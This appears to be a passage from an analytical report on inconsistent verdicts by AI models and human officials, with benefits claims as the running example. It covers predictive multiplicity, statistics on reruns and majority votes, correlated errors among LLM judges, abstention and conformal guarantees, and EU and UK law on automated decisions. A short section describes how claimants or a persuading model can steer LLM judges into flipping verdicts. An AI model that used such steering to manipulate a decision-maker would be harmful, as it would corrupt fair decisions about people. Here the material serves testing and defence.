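Psychiatrists also tried to improve agreement by replacing loose descriptions of disorders with explicit criteria. Rhodes reports that in field trials of the DSM-5, the US diagnostic manual, agreement was still only "questionable" for six diagnoses and even lower for three others.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes noise audits, in which an organisation has several staff members judge the same files separately and compares their answers. The book distinguishes three kinds of variation. With level noise, one official grants more claims overall than another. With pattern noise, one official is generous to carers with irregular hours and strict with students, while a colleague does the opposite. With occasion noise, the same official decides the same file differently on different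 days. Rerunning a model tests for something like occasion noise, whereas comparing different models picks up the other two.

Studies of court records often compare decision-makers' averages. *Measuring Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), by Anderson, Kling and Stith, found that the average sentences of two typical US judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. But two judges' averages may match even if they disagree about every defendant, for example when one gives long sentences for fraud and short ones for theft, and the other does the reverse. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, documents disparities in US asylum decisions, where being assigned a stricter decision-maker can mean deportation.

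National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) argues that machines are inconsistent in a different way from people. In the 12,000 tests it describes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 answered legal tasks 1,000 times each, with settings chosen to keep the answers the same. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions, but only 17–61% consistent when applying the law to complicated new facts and less than 26% consistent when finding legal authorities. On simpler tasks, consistency rose to 62–92% for applying the law and 21–75% for finding authorities. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the outcome changed less often than these figures suggest.

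According to the article, which gives no figures for the comparison, human inconsistency tends to follow patterns with physical or psychological causes, whereas AI inconsistency is random noise with no discernible trigger. The description of AI fits reruns well enough, but many other flips have an obvious trigger, such as a challenge or a change in the order of the arguments. Some also go mostly in one direction. When the experimenters in the safety-judge study added irrelevant version numbers and review dates to the policy, 43 of 800 verdicts changed, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. People also vary in ways that nobody can trace to a cause.

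Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. If a model gets a clear case wrong on 10% of runs, independently each time, a majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition does not correct a systematic error, such as a tendency to be stricter when a policy looks official. But investigators can discover that tendency and correct it, and a claimant who knows about it can cite it in a complaint.

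These studies don't show whether models or officials are more consistent overall, because they used different cases and measured consistency in different ways. An office could find out only by giving models and officials the same files.

### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

A model can give consistent verdicts that still depend on luck. The office normally trains several candidate models and keeps one. If a discarded model was just as accurate but would have refused a claimant, she gets a grant only because the office kept the one that approved her. Rerunning or rewording her application won't reveal this.

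*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well disagree about individuals. Its example has 100 cases and four simple models. Translated into benefits terms, suppose a top-up goes to people who receive exactly one of two other payments. Of 100 claimants, 25 receive neither payment, 25 only the first, 25 only the second, and 25 both. The office uses a linear model, which gives points for each payment and compares the total with a threshold. No such model can get all four groups right, but there are four ways to get three of them right.

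| Payments received | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | grant |
| Only the first | grant | grant | refuse | grant | grant |
| Only the second | grant | grant | grant | refuse | grant |
| Both | refuse | grant | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each model is 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. The discrepancy, as Marx and colleagues define it, is the largest share of verdicts that switching models could change, which is 50% here. The ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different verdict from at least one competing model, which is 100% here. Yet none of these cases is contested, because anyone who knows the rule can decide them all correctly, and so could a slightly more flexible model.

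Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. The best linear model misclassified 32.7% of people. Among linear models with error rates at most one percentage point higher, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race in predictions of violent crime, at 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

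These figures count every linear model within the tolerance, including many that nobody would build. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models using a common method with different settings, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy was 7%.

Accuracy limits how many predictions can change when one model replaces another. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For the COMPAS models, this allows disagreement on up to 66.4% of people. If the best model erred on only 2% of cases, a competitor with an error rate one percentage point higher could disagree with it on at most 5%. The ambiguity can still be large, because many different competitors may each disagree with the best model about different people.

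Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models by the same method, each on a different random sample of the same training records. They measured how often two of the models agreed about a person, and called this probability self-consistency. In one illustration, 100 models all predicted that one defendant would reoffend but split about evenly on another, so self-consistency is 1 for the first defendant and about 0.5 for the second.

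With 101 models of a more flexible type, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly on them. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was effectively 0.5, so their prediction depended almost entirely on which records were in the training sample. As Cooper and colleagues point out, high self-consistency doesn't show that a prediction is right, because all the models can make the same mistake.

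An even split doesn't show that a case is contested, either. The records may contain too little information about that person, in which case more evidence would help. Or a better model may give a clear answer, as it does for everyone in the top-up example.

### One system everywhere

Whether an arbitrary verdict wrongs someone may depend on how many other decision-makers use the same system. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances. Their main example is the use of one algorithm, or several based on the same data, in many settings. The same person may then be repeatedly shut out of opportunities for no good reason.

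*The Algorithmic Leviathan* notes that a single system can replace thousands of people, each of whom had their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant who tries all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is one in ten. Suitable applicants get an average of one wrong rejection each in both cases, but with the shared model, all the wrong rejections fall on the same tenth of them.

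Claimants can apply for Carer's Allowance only through a benefits office, even when people make the decisions. If the office has several officials, a second application may reach one who sees the case differently, whereas a single deterministic model would repeat any mistake it made on the first.

Someone might reply that when the reasons for granting and refusing a claim are balanced, the office must still decide, and letting a stray comma settle it is no worse than tossing a coin. Creel and Hellman's view supports part of this reply, since they hold that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies.

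But models can tie on overall accuracy even when a person's case has a clear answer. The four models in the top-up example are equally accurate overall, yet every claimant has one right answer. The reply covers only cases that would remain balanced after a careful look at all the evidence, so it doesn't excuse the safety judges' unreasonable flips, at least where the records really were clear.

Even then, some ways of breaking a tie are better than others. Marx and colleagues suggest that an organisation might give the favourable verdict to people on whom competing models disagree. This could help loan applicants and defendants seeking release, although it would also produce more wrong favourable verdicts. It could harm Carer's Allowance claimants, who may have to repay money they should not have received.

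The office could instead choose among equally accurate models by a further standard, such as equal accuracy for different groups. This didn't single out one model on COMPAS, where Marx and colleagues still found 102 models within one percentage point of the best on both accuracy and fairness.

People can also plan for a rule they know in advance. The £204 earnings limit is arbitrary in that £205 would have served about as well, but a carer can compare it with her payslip before she accepts an extra shift. She can't prepare for a verdict that depends on where an exception appears in the model's instructions.

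## How much weight a fragile verdict deserves, and how to test it

A model can be accurate overall but much less reliable on claims where its verdict flips. Suppose its verdict is steady on 800 of 1,000 claims and flips on the other 200, and it is correct on 97% of the steady ones but only 62% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but someone who puts 90% confidence in every verdict trusts the fragile ones far too much and the steady ones slightly too little.

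### What a verdict is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a verdict should change someone's belief. Suppose that, before running the model, an official thinks a carer has a 50% chance of qualifying. On claims like hers, the model grants 90% of those that qualify and 10% of those that don't. Out of 200 such claims, half of which qualify, it grants 90 that qualify and 10 that don't, so a grant raises the chance that she qualifies to 90%. If the model instead granted 55% of the claims that qualify and 45% of those that don't, a grant would raise the chance only to 55%.

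In general, a grant multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is 9 for the first model and about 1.2 for the second. The starting odds matter too. If four in five applicants qualify, they are 4 to 1, and a refusal by the first model divides them by 9, leaving a 31% chance that the carer qualifies. A refusal by the second model leaves a 77% chance, so the refusal is probably wrong, and the office would make fewer mistakes by ignoring it.

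The rates have to come from claims like the one being decided. The office can estimate them by grouping past claims with known answers by how easily the verdict flipped, then counting the mistakes in each group. But it can't treat every rerun as fresh evidence. Two grants in a row would justify multiplying the odds by 9 twice only if the two runs' errors were independent, and a model that misunderstands a rule in one run will probably misunderstand it in the next.

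### What a flip costs near the threshold

Let p be the probability that granting is right, a the cost of a wrong refusal and b the cost of a wrong grant. Granting has an expected loss of (1 − p)b, and refusing has an expected loss of pa. The two are equal when p is b/(a + b), which is the best threshold, t. The difference between them is

pa − (1 − p)b = (a + b)(p − t),

so choosing the worse verdict costs |p − t| times the sum of the two error costs.

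Suppose a wrong refusal costs £3,000, counting the harm to the carer, and a wrong grant costs £1,000. The threshold is then 0.25, not 0.5. At p = 0.27, refusing costs only £80 more than granting on average, but at p = 0.9 it costs £2,600 more. A flip at the threshold therefore costs the office little when averaged over many claims, but it decides whether the carer gets the whole allowance or nothing.

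A case at the threshold is still expensive, because the office is guessing and either verdict has an expected loss of £750. Switching verdicts saves nothing, but finding out the right answer would save £750 on average, more than at any other value of p. Further evidence is therefore worth most in close cases, as long as it could settle them.

The argument that flips cost little fails if p is badly estimated. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.24 but the true value is 0.8. The office refuses the claim, believing that the choice hardly matters, and loses £2,200 more on average than it would have by granting the claim.

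Errors of this kind are common in LLM judges. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4-turbo choose between pairs of chatbot answers. It picked the answer most people preferred in 72% of pairs, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points and was usually too high. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked four open models to state their confidence as a number. On each of three benchmarks, those numbers distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an office would have to check that on its own cases.

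The argument also fails if interested parties can steer cases across the threshold. Suppose the office grants 100 claims that sit at the threshold, 25 of which are good. Then 100 people who don't qualify learn which phrases raise the score and move their claims to the threshold too. Now only one in eight of the claims there is good, and granting one costs £500 more on average than refusing it. Because steered flips all favour whoever is steering, they don't partly cancel out like flips caused by rounding, which go in both directions.

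### How many reruns are enough

If a model departs from its usual verdict on 5% of runs, the chance that 59 runs all agree is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So an official who sees 59 identical verdicts can rule out a departure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but fewer identical verdicts would rule out only higher rates at that confidence.

| Identical verdicts in a row | Departure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
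| --- | --- |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

If one of the verdicts differs, the office needs 93 runs instead of 59 to rule out 5%. In practice it can usually stop at the first difference, which shows that the case is close. A few runs will also catch most of the worst cases. If the model departs from its usual verdict 30% of the time, five runs will all agree only about 17% of the time.

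The same arithmetic applies to a whole caseload. If the office picks 59 claims at random, runs each one twice and sees no flips, it can rule out a flip rate above 5% across all its claims. But any one claim could still flip much more often than that, because the flips may be concentrated in a few claims.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found this kind of concentration. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time. Sometimes a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't all be right. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of the possible triples formed such a loop, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate of loops can affect many documents. The results for Mistral Small are stronger evidence of concentration. If its loops had been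 scattered at random, about 90% of documents would have had one. Only half did, and in the worst document 30% of the triples formed loops.

A deterministic model gives the same verdict every time it is rerun on the same input, so the office has to test it with different wordings. Someone can reword the application several times without altering the facts, and the office can run each version. If 59 random rewordings all get the same verdict, the office can rule out a flip rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. That result covers only the kind of rewording that writer produces, because another writer might make changes the first never thought of.

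Reversing the order of the arguments takes only one extra run. Badshah and colleagues' SCOPE method has the judge model compare two answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities. For example, if the model gives the claimant's side a 90% chance when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the office can see that the order strongly affected the probability. With one 14-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult prompts, averaging raised accuracy only from 75.2% to 76.6%. It improved the ranking of verdicts by reliability more, scoring a right verdict above a wrong one 78% of the time, up from 70%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

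### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a model makes random mistakes on 10% of runs for most claims. On one claim in 20, though, it misapplies a rule and gets the verdict wrong on 90% of runs. The office runs the model nine times on every claim and takes the majority verdict.

| | Single run | Majority of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on ordinary claims | 10% | 0.09% |
| Wrong on misunderstood claims | 90% | 99.9% |
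| Wrong overall | 14% | 5.1% |

Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes but makes verdicts on the misunderstood claims slightly less accurate. A carer with one of those claims has a one in ten chance of a right verdict from a single run, and almost no chance from the vote. Even voting over 101 runs of each claim would leave the overall error rate at 5%.

Combining verdicts from different models may help little, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict matched most people's answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage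 points. Kohli calculated that nine models with the same individual error rates would have been right 94% of the time on the first set if they had made their mistakes independently.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. When the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) votes. The correlation here was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

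Unanimity among the nine models was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. They all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the models' errors overlapped nearly as much on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. On those items, the nine models were worth 2.7 independent votes.

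Several of these models are no longer current, and newer ones won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A panel is still useful for finding disputed cases, because disagreement among models predicts which verdicts will flip under pressure. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, but when it was split, its majority was right only 63% of the time. An official should treat a unanimous verdict as stronger evidence than a split one, even though both come from a panel with an average accuracy of 72%.

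### Why random tests miss deliberate manipulation

All the tests so far change the case without trying to flip the verdict. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a case can pass an enormous number of such tests and still be very close to the boundary.

Suppose the boundary near a case is flat and the margin is ε. A tester makes random changes of length up to δ, in n dimensions. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

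½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, n is 3,072. If random changes are up to five times as long as the margin, each has at most about a 3 in 10²⁸ chance of flipping the verdict. A person who knows the right direction can flip it with a single change as long as the margin.

Sutton and colleagues checked this on networks that each distinguished two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture, such as aeroplanes and cats. Deliberate changes fooled the networks on about 90% of test pictures. The researchers then made 2,000 random changes to each of those pictures, with several limits on the size of the change.

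| Maximum length, compared with the deliberate change | Pictures on which any of the 2,000 random changes worked |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.2% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

Random changes worked more often than the formula allows for a flat boundary. Either the real boundary is irregular, or the deliberate attack searched along only one direction and missed a shorter route across. Deliberate changes were still far more effective than random ones, especially on bigger pictures. Deliberate attacks on two networks trained on ImageNet worked on 94% and 97% of pictures, but random changes ten times as large worked on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those pictures.

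Random changes can cross a flat boundary if they are long enough. For a CIFAR-10 picture, roughly one in six crosses it when the changes are about 55 times as long as the margin. Randomised smoothing uses noise on this scale, so it can give a useful certificate without an impossible number of samples.

Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception. If the distance between typical cases and the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, even fairly small random changes will flip a fixed share of those cases. So testing with random changes can reveal that a model has almost no margin, but it can't distinguish a modest margin from a large one.

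The formula applies to numbers, but the same problem arises with text. In *Jagged Judges*, a persuading model that adapted its objections to the judge's replies changed far more verdicts than random characters did, although its objections were also much bigger changes. An office that worries about manipulation should therefore test for it directly, by letting testers or another model edit an application, see the result, keep whatever helped and try again. If they find an edit that works, the case is open to manipulation. If they don't, a better search might still find one, and only a certificate can rule that out. The test may also exaggerate the danger, because a real claimant who sees only the final verdict and can't apply repeatedly has much less feedback to guide their edits.

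### When to pass a case on

If the office abstains on some cases, Chow's rule (1970) gives the best thresholds, provided p is known. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for a penalty of 1 per error and c per referral, where c is below one half. The model should decide only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it refers every case where p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

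When the two errors have different costs, the thresholds are no longer symmetrical. Suppose the errors cost £3,000 and £1,000, as before, and an official can find the right answer for £300. Granting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × £1,000, which is below £300 when p is above 0.7. Refusing has an expected loss of p × £3,000, which is below £300 when p is below 0.1. The office should therefore grant above 0.7, refuse below 0.1 and refer everything in between to the official.

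*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, states that a referral must cost more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. The limit is tighter here, because even a guess at the threshold has an expected loss of only £750, so a referral that costs more than that is never worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the official gets the answer right. If officials make mistakes, the expected cost of those mistakes has to be added to the £300, which narrows the band.

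Chow's rule depends on p, and it performs poorly when estimates of p contain significant errors, according to earlier work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Badshah and colleagues show the same for LLM judges in *SCOPE*. They accepted only verdicts in which the model had at least 90% confidence, which should have kept the error rate below 10%, but on one benchmark between 18% and 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

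One partial remedy is to avoid estimating p exactly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that applying the rule requires only knowing which side of each threshold a case falls on. The office could train one classifier to decide whether p is above 0.7 and another to decide whether it is above 0.1. It would grant if the first classifier puts p above 0.7, refuse if the second does not put p above 0.1, and refer otherwise. These classifiers can still be wrong, so the office needs a way to check the results against real cases.

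### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model and an office's officials have both rated the same 99 past applications from 1 to 5 for the strength of their evidence. The office finds the 90th smallest of the 99 gaps between the model's rating and the official's. If that gap is 1 and the model rates a new application 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5.

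The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the official's rating if the new application comes from the same mix as the old ones. Its gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the others. For a yes-or-no verdict, the set may contain "grant", "refuse" or both, and the office can refer the cases where it contains both.

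When there are several possible answers, a short list can be useful in itself. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that produces such a list, then picks one answer only if it can certify the choice. For Personal Independence Payment, a list that contained only the standard and enhanced rates would let the office start paying the standard rate while an official decided whether the enhanced rate was due.

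Gupta and Kumar applied conformal prediction to the judges that rated summaries. At a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets for relevance contained about three of the five possible ratings, while those for fluency contained nearly all five. A set of all five is certain to include the right rating but does nothing to narrow it down. Gupta and Kumar recommend using the width of the set as a warning about the individual case, but their version can't really provide one, because it allows the same gap around the model's rating in every case. The width therefore depends only on how close that rating is to the end of the scale, and an easy summary rated 3 gets the same width as a difficult one rated 3.

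A more fundamental limit of these methods is that they guarantee 90% coverage only on average, which may not hold for the kind of case at hand. Suppose 90% of claimants are employees and the rest are self-employed. If the sets contain the right answer for 96% of employees but only 40% of the self-employed, the average is still just above 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

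No useful method can fix this completely without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that if a method guarantees 95% for every individual, whatever the data are like, its forecasts of a quantity such as blood pressure must have infinite average width. They then prove that guaranteeing 95% only for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients still makes the forecasts very wide, because a method can do essentially no better than aim for 99.5% overall. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys more recent attempts to relax the requirement. The simplest option for the office is to name in advance the groups it cares about. If it has enough past claims from self-employed carers, it can calibrate a separate set for them.

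The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. An office that calibrated its model when the earnings limit was £196 would need to recalibrate it on new cases after the limit rose to £204, or if claimants learned which phrases tended to get favourable verdicts. In contested cases, the "right answer" in the guarantee is only what officials decided in the past.

### The workload that abstention creates

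SCOPE uses past cases to choose how confident a verdict must be before the office accepts it. For a target error rate of 10%, each accepted verdict that was right adds 0.1 points, and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the lowest confidence cutoff at which the points from past cases total at least one. Ten accepted verdicts are enough if all of them were right.

This holds the error rate to 10% on average over the sets of past cases the office might have collected, but an unlucky set can still produce a cutoff that is too loose. A stricter approach uses the same calculation as the 59 reruns. To be 95% confident that one particular cutoff keeps errors below 10%, the office needs 29 accepted verdicts without a mistake.

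Jung and colleagues used a bound of this stricter kind. Three models of increasing cost judged pairs of summaries, and each passed a case on if its confidence was too low. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it decided every case.

The number of cases left undecided depends on the task and the model. At a 10% error target, SCOPE decided between 25% and 98% of cases. The table applies SCOPE's results for Llama 3.1 70B on the hardest of the three benchmarks to an imaginary office with 100,000 claims a year. The last column assumes that the error rate equals the target.

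| Target error rate | Claims the model decides | Claims for officials | Wrong verdicts by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7,200 | 92,800 | 360 |
| 10% | 54,300 | 45,700 | 5,430 |
| 15% | 79,000 | 21,000 | 11,850 |
| 20% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 |

At half an hour per claim, a 10% target would take officials about 23,000 hours a year, and a 5% target about 46,000. Benefit claims may be easier than the benchmark, where people chose between chatbot answers and often had no clear standard. A stronger model would also leave officials less work. But the trade-off would remain, and sending officials only a few cases can't improve accuracy much. When Zhang and Evans had a robust network skip the 2% of pictures that people disputed most, its accuracy under attack could have risen by at most 1.2 points, even if it had got every skipped picture wrong.

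More evidence can reduce the number of cases a model leaves undecided without loosening the error target. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model checked another model's answers to factual questions. If it wasn't confident enough, it searched the web and tried again before abstaining. At a 20% error target, searching raised the share of cases one small model could decide from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. At a 5% target, no model decided more than 21% of cases on any of the four sets, even with searching. In 14–29% of cases, the search results made the model less certain.

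The proof in that study covers cutoffs fixed in advance, but the main method tries many pairs of cutoffs and keeps the one that decides the most past cases. That can make the chosen pair look safer than it is, so the researchers also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search. In their tests, the average error rate still stayed at or below the target, including when they repeated the web searches for two of the sets three months later, after many of the pages had changed. For a benefits office, the equivalent of a web search might be a request for a missing payslip, which would settle many earnings cases. It wouldn't help with a carer whose facts are all on file but whose nights the officials would count differently.

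## Review and appeal when a verdict is fragile

Officials can disagree about how to count the nights a carer works. If a model rejects a carer's claim in such a case, but would have approved it with slightly different wording, she needs someone with the power to reconsider it. Most institutions that use AI in disputes promise that a person makes the decision and the model only helps. That protects her only if the person would sometimes decide differently from the model.

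### Who decides now

The Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, had 80,200 cases waiting at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). In June 2026 the government announced AI legal assistants to help reduce the backlog. Its press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, says they will support "legal professionals and staff" with routine work, including research and case analysis. The only new tool it mentions for Crown Court judges would help schedule trials. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported that the assistants would also help judges, and that nobody had built them yet. The government plans to test them in controlled settings before any court uses them.

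Judges would still decide every case. Law Gazette quoted the Lady Chief Justice as saying, "We are not talking about AI doing the judging." The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary adopted the same position in its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its 2025 guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name.

Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* reports that the guidance also warns judges against using AI for legal research or analysis. But a judge who follows this advice may still read an analysis that a lawyer or clerk prepared with one of the new assistants. Suttle, who ran the contests between AI advocates, told Legal Futures that such a tool is "shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make", especially when they are short of time. HMCTS (2026), the courts service, is also exploring the use of AI to summarise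 cases. Even a summary could affect a decision, since retelling a story reversed about a quarter of models' moral verdicts. It is not known whether AI summaries sway human judges as much.

Some courts elsewhere have gone further. Harvard Law School reports that Brazil's courts, which have a backlog of about 80 million cases, increasingly use AI to process claims, and that some judges and lawyers now use it for the decisions themselves. In arbitration, the parties agree to a private decision-maker. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it.

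Benefits offices have used automation for much longer. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for benefit advances, and staff then decide whether to pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme left much less to staff. It averaged people's yearly income across the year, then demanded repayment for periods when they had earned less than that average and had been entitled to the money. Suttle cites Robodebt as a warning about relying too heavily on automated systems. Robodebt's verdicts were repeatable, so testing for flips would not have exposed the mistake.

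### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in its Annex III include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a tool that drafts judgments or suggests how precedents apply to the facts as high-risk, but not one that transcribes hearings or searches case law by keyword. The classification also depends on the user, so the same case-analysis assistant could be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when one side's lawyer does.

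These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Some systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

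Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the Act doesn't define consistent performance. They suggest it could mean that a measure such as accuracy varies little over time. By that standard, a model that is 90% accurate on the same set of claims in March and September is consistent, even if it made its mistakes on different claims each time and so changed 20% of its verdicts. The Act also calls for accuracy figures for particular groups of people, but these are averages too, so they can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

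Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Standards writers could read this as covering verdicts that change on a rerun, after a rewording or under pressure from a claimant. They could then require providers to publish flip rates alongside accuracy. Otherwise, a provider could report good average accuracy and leave out the flips.

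The European Commission's *Article 14* says the person overseeing a system must be able to do several things, including understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. It requires a verdict from two people only for certain uses of biometric identification, so one overseer is enough for a benefit claim. That person could reverse a fragile refusal, but only if the system or the office showed that it was fragile. The AI Act doesn't specifically require them to run the tests that would reveal this.

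Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113 apparently doesn't postpone it. But Article 113 does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear how anyone can use the right before December 2027. AlgoSoc warns that an organisation might also avoid the duty to explain by arguing that its system falls under an exception to the high-risk category.

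Even a full explanation might not mention that the verdict was fragile. The office could truthfully tell the carer that the model refused her because her nights didn't count as care, without mentioning that it had granted the same claim on another run.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, they can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Where a law permits it, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The right doesn't depend on the system's average accuracy, so it can help someone with one unstable verdict.

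The reach of Article 22 depends on what "solely" means. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* describes a bank employee who formally refused a loan but relied heavily on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. On that reasoning, an office can't avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the model decides. A commentary published by Mondaq argues that human intervention must involve real deliberation.

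In 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that the court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to telling them their margin. But a verdict can also flip when the model is rerun or a clause is moved, even though the person's data stays the same, and this kind of explanation could miss that.

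Neither EU law applies to a British benefits office. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its limits on automated decisions. An organisation can now make many important decisions by machine alone, as long as people can object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which a carer's claim may well contain.

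### How appeal courts treat close calls

Courts have long had to deal with decisions that could reasonably have gone either way. An appeal court usually considers a question of law afresh. But when the first judge had to weigh competing considerations, as in deciding which parent a child should live with, it generally intervenes only if the judge made an error of principle or reached a result outside the range within which reasonable judges could differ. Two judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar facts, and both decisions can survive an appeal.

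The reasons for this deference mostly don't apply to a model. A trial judge has seen the witnesses, whereas the model has only read a file that the reviewer can read too. The law also gives the choice to a particular judge, who is accountable for it. The one reason that does apply is that people need disputes to end, and a full second hearing takes time and money.

An appeal court also assumes that the judge reached the result by weighing the case. In 2007 Virginia's highest court removed Judge James Shull, whose misconduct included tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. Tossing a coin was an unreasonable way to decide, even though either choice might have been reasonable. If moving an irrelevant clause would have turned a refusal into a grant, the refusal has much the same defect, even if a careful official could also have refused the claim.

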